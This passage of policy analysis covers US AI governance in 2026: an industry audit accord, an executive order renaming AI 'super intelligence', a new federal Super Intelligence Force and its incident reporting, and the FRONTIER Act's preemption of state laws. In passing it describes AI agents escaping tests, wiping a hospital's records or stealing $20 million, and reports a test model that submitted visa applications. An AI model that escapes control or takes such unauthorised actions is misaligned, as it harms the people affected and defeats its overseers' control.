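The accord could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes several ways, the most direct being a claim of deception. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, regulators or private parties could accuse it of a deceptive practice. If the company is publicly traded and the false statement would matter to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could act too. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency already has an open inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

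The effect on reasonable care is less direct but could reach companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's position. Usual industry practice is evidence of that but does not settle the question. Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and wipes a hospital's appointment records, and the developer has never hired an outside auditor. The hospital's lawyers could show the jury that six of the industry's biggest companies called such controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and thought every frontier company should have them.

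The developer could reasonably reply that six signatures on a voluntary pledge are not an industry custom, particularly if some of the six have not hired auditors themselves. The hospital would also have to prove that an audit would have prevented the escape. The accord is therefore weak evidence today, and its future strength depends mostly on whether the signatories honor it. If outside audits become routine, insurers and large customers may start to require them, and a developer without one will find it harder to argue that it is careful.

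The promise to meet and set standards carries a legal risk. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies could fairly easily defend an agreement on how to audit a monitoring system, but an agreement to train models more slowly restricts what customers can buy, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Trump cannot exempt the companies from antitrust statutes, so their lawyers will probably steer the meetings away from speed, the issue Amodei had raised.

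The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, but they did not ask Congress to do so now.

### Executive Order 14434

The order Trump signed the same day renames AI "super intelligence" in federal documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he had argued in a speech to the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council the day after the speech.

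Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, describes the name change as an attempt to improve AI's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The new name may not help, since in another poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

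Trump also made it policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. NIST has already posted a notice that it is changing its communications. On 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY", but the order contains no penalty. Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their terms carefully when they write to agencies, and says they may want to keep the old term when citing a statute or contract that uses it.

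For now the two terms mean the same thing. Trump adopted the definition of AI already in federal law, which Mondaq summarises as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models.

A new definition could matter more. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed wording for a statute. Kratsios had to:

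- assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one;
- propose matching changes to other statutes that use the term;
- recommend any further presidential or agency action.

Trump did not require him to publish the proposal. According to Mondaq, it could affect statutes including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise both NIST's work on AI standards and research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress limited the definition to the most advanced systems, NIST might lose a clear mandate to write standards for ordinary software that ranks job applicants.

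The wording could also affect how much state law a future preemption statute would override. If "super intelligence" meant all AI, a ban on state regulation of it would override laws on hiring tools, such as Colorado's. If it meant only frontier models, Colorado's law would survive, but the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois could still be overridden.

### The Super Intelligence Force

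At the time of the accord Trump also talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee AI. On 4 October he announced a smaller body, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is unclear whether the Force replaces the committee. Four officials lead it:

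- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair and is building the system through which companies report incidents.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

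The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, which, counting from the meeting, gives it until 12 February 2027. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

They did agree to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Crowell & Moring instead says the Force itself will produce a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be due on 1 February if that period began with Trump's announcement. Either way, the Force needs the science advisers' findings by about the start of February if they are to influence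 its decisions. By early December the Force had apparently published nothing further.

The subject of "model control" and the reporting system both come from the summer's incidents. Michael is supposed to design the system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. That week the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The wording suggests that officials thought some company had been slow to report a problem. Stan says the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

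Anthropic probably does not have to report that case to California, because a model filing visa applications during a test is not a serious enough incident. The Force wants companies to report much less serious failures, but nobody has yet identified a penalty for companies that don't. By contrast, California can fine a large developer for hiding the few incidents its law covers.

Officials could look for a legal basis in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but that would be awkward after Trump revoked the reporting requirement that Biden had based on it. They could also rely on the companies' fear of another export letter.

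Michael's role creates a further difficulty because Anthropic would now be reporting its own failures to a senior Pentagon official. The company was still in dispute with the Pentagon when it received the "supply-chain risk" label in March. Cybersecurity agencies generally get franker reports when they have no quarrel with the sender and no power over its contracts.

The Force does not appear to have taken a position on state AI laws. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not list governors or state legislators. Ferguson's FTC drafted the theory that federal law overrides Colorado's rules on bias. The Justice Department's task force, which has absorbed the group set up to challenge state AI laws, is the department's main contact with the Force, according to The National Law Review's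 *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also advises on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The Force will therefore hear arguments against state laws from its own members and partners, while states will have to present their case without being asked.

The reporting system could still be enforced through state law, because California and New York can accept a federal incident standard in place of their own. If Michael published one with comparable deadlines and a state accepted it, a developer that chose to follow it would face state penalties for reporting late. A private hotline to the Pentagon would not qualify, because a state would need to see the standard before accepting it.

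### Embedded evaluators and the signatories' record

Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, which goes further than an audit. Amodei had proposed this step in his September essay, along with coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

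An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company while it builds and tests its models. In the earlier example, an alert that should have taken ten minutes took six hours. An auditor who came once a year might discover the delay from the logs months later. An evaluator working alongside the test team could notice it the same day and ask the team to stop the agents. The evaluator could also see decisions that leave little trace in the records, such as skipping a test because a launch was close.

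But evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access, and may grow reluctant to embarrass people they work with every day. The arrangement's value will depend on who pays the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whether they may publish a concern or take it to the government. The accord settles none of these questions, whereas Illinois law will at least partly settle the first and last for auditors there.

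The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably satisfy that layer by keeping their existing promise. It changes more for the other four signatories. Musk had posted "Dario is right" after the essay, but Zuckerberg had suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown.

It is hard to tell what any of the six has done since, because none has to announce when it hires an auditor or appoints a board committee. Clayton and Cairncross's working group could fix much of this by asking each signatory to name its auditor, the date of its first assessment and the directors on its committee. These details would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Without those disclosures, the first systematic evidence may come from the audit reports that Illinois will require.

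## The bills that would write preemption into law

The companies that signed the September accord left legislation for later, but the White House had been asking Congress for a statute on state AI laws since the spring. Trump's December 2025 order could pressure states but not override their laws, so preemption required legislation. After two failed attempts to attach preemption to other bills, House leaders and the administration hoped in March 2026 to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

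### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump had ordered in December, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It makes recommendations in seven policy areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the proposal explicitly calls on Congress to legislate, whereas the administration's earlier AI documents set out a strategy. The framework is not a bill, so members of Congress would have to write the legal text.

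The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws imposing undue burdens. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models. They could not penalise a developer because someone else broke the law with its model, or burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. They would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud, their zoning powers, and their control over the state government's own use of AI. The standard would probably preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they regulate development.

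The White House asked for much less on testing. It wanted national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand frontier models, but it did not propose requiring developers to test their models or submit them to anyone. It also wanted no new regulatory body, and Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) report in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that it warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. The criticism is fair on frontier safety, because under the framework Congress would have removed the state rules without adding federal ones.

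### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined Obernolte and Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

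The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens once a model is deployed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Congress could have renewed the ban. Trahan's office told Saxena that the ban would cover California's AB 2013, the law on training data summaries that xAI is fighting in court, and parts of a California law on watermarking AI content.

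In return, frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also have had to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, this auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its safety plan and judged whether the plan was good enough. Illinois requires only the first of these checks. The summary also describes a shield for auditors against claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This would have made the work easier to insure but weakened one reason to do it carefully.

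The House draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CAISI's guidelines would have remained voluntary.

Preemption split both parties. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had led the House task force on AI with Obernolte, said with colleagues that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, rejected any limit on states' power to keep workers safe.

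A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split the draft up. The Science Committee approved its part in July, but by mid-September none of it had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It uses the same threshold as the three states' laws, 10²⁶ training operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

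| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an independent audit every year; register with the Commerce Department |
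| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

Under the bill's spending test, a start-up that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer, even though its revenue would be too low for the main duties in any of the three states. Incident reporting would also be broader, because any loss of control over a frontier model would count. A developer would have to report the agent in the earlier example that escaped and stole $20 million without hurting anyone.

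A verifier would have to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder than an auditor's task because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That would give verifiers a reason to be strict even though developers hire them.

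Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", but no developer would need government approval or a government test before releasing a model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

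If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what it needed to do to get Fable 5 back. Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. It might not stop another export letter, though, because Lutnick cited a different ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

### What section 9 would take from the states

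Section 9(b) would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, including their test results;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

The savings clauses protect general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. California's rule on training data summaries would probably survive, because it does not concern catastrophic risk, and so would the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois. The bill therefore covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date.

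The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means later than the federal Act, California could argue that its safety law, in force since January 2026, is not new. If it means additional to the federal duties, a state could keep any rule that only repeated them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary.

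The bill also leaves a gap for models below its threshold. Section 9 defines a "developer" as anyone who builds an AI model, however small, and its clause on incident reporting covers any "AI model". A company with a biological model trained on 10²⁴ operations would have no federal duty to report the theft of its weights, and a state might not be able to impose one.

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version. It would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office promised the full text later, but it had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she also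 wants broader incident reporting and new audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In July his office presented the bill as a "uniform national standard" that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). He would lose much of what he had bargained for if the bill set only a floor, which states could exceed.

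### One audit rule under three texts

Suppose a state passes a law requiring two kinds of audit. Every developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every six months to check whether it is following its safety plan. Every hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first must have the results audited once a year.

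| Part of the state law | June draft: three-year moratorium | July bill: section 9(b) | November outline: floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of developers every six months | Suspended for three years | Barred with no end date | Survives if it counts as more protective |
| The same audit, but every two years | Suspended for three years | Barred with no end date | Gives way to the annual federal audit |
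| Yearly audit of hospitals | Survives | Survives, if it puts no duty on the developer | Probably survives |

If the June draft had become law on 1 March 2027, the state could have begun enforcing its developer audit on 1 March 2030, unless Congress had extended the ban. Under section 9(b), the state would need a new act of Congress to enforce the audit. In both cases the developer would still face a federal audit, which is the main difference from the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. The moratorium would have covered automated decisions, so it would probably have blocked the hospital audit too.

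Section 9(b) would still preempt any part of the hospital rule that made the hospital's supplier hand over the results of its own catastrophic-risk tests, because that part would impose a duty on a developer.

Under the federal floor, it can be hard to tell whether a state law is more protective. A state might require audits every six months, which is stricter than the annual requirement, but let an auditor own shares in the developer, which the federal bill forbids. A judge could compare the two laws as a whole or rule by rule. Under a rule-by-rule comparison, the developer would follow the state's audit schedule and the federal ban on shareholding. If the full text of Trahan's bill doesn't specify which comparison applies, companies will have to settle the question in court.

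### The arguments for a ceiling and for a floor

CCIA, the technology trade group, wants a single standard. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging audits of a handful of frontier developers. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, made a more modest case at a panel in December, according to Keith. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. He wanted harmonised rules and worried that small businesses would withdraw services from states where compliance was too hard.

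The leading developers have less reason to object to the federal duties. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both they and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. The developers have disagreed about preemption. OpenAI and Google asked for it in 2025, while Anthropic opposed that year's moratorium. Section 9(b) would give all of them one set of rules on catastrophic risk. If federal law set only a minimum standard, a company might have to satisfy both federal auditors and Illinois's, though it could probably use much of the same evidence for both.

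EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to pass a national law that matches the states' strongest rules and leaves any direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Few states would then have a reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a single standard, though they would have to follow stricter rules.

State officials mainly worry about losing the ability to respond when the technology changes. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House helped to stop, called states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress could copy. Broadband Breakfast notes that section 9(b) would block the core of his bill, though the savings clause would protect its rules for minors. The July text gives the states' worry some basis, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for federal coverage but not lower them. If an administration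 hostile to regulation raised them too far, section 9(b) could leave the exempted developers with no state rules either. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations, but only while there was a federal duty to enforce.

The White House has not publicly backed either version of the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would give the White House part of what it sought in March, but in return it would have to accept new federal regulation of developers, including licensed verifiers. The version that sets a federal floor would give it even less, because the state frontier laws it wants to remove would survive wherever they were stricter than the federal rules.

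### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass laws that go beyond a federal floor.

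H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but neither is known to have happened. Trahan should find it easier to pass her version in the new House. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Trahan may therefore have to bargain over preemption again, with Republican senators or with the White House.

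Republicans have one more chance to use their majorities to pass preemption, in the annual defence bill. This year's public fight over the bill is about exports of AI chips to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. Preemption is not known to be among the proposed additions, though the bill was not final at the start of December.

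Democrats have not settled how to handle AI in the new Congress either. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. On the December panel, Schruers expected some federal legislation but doubted it would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year.
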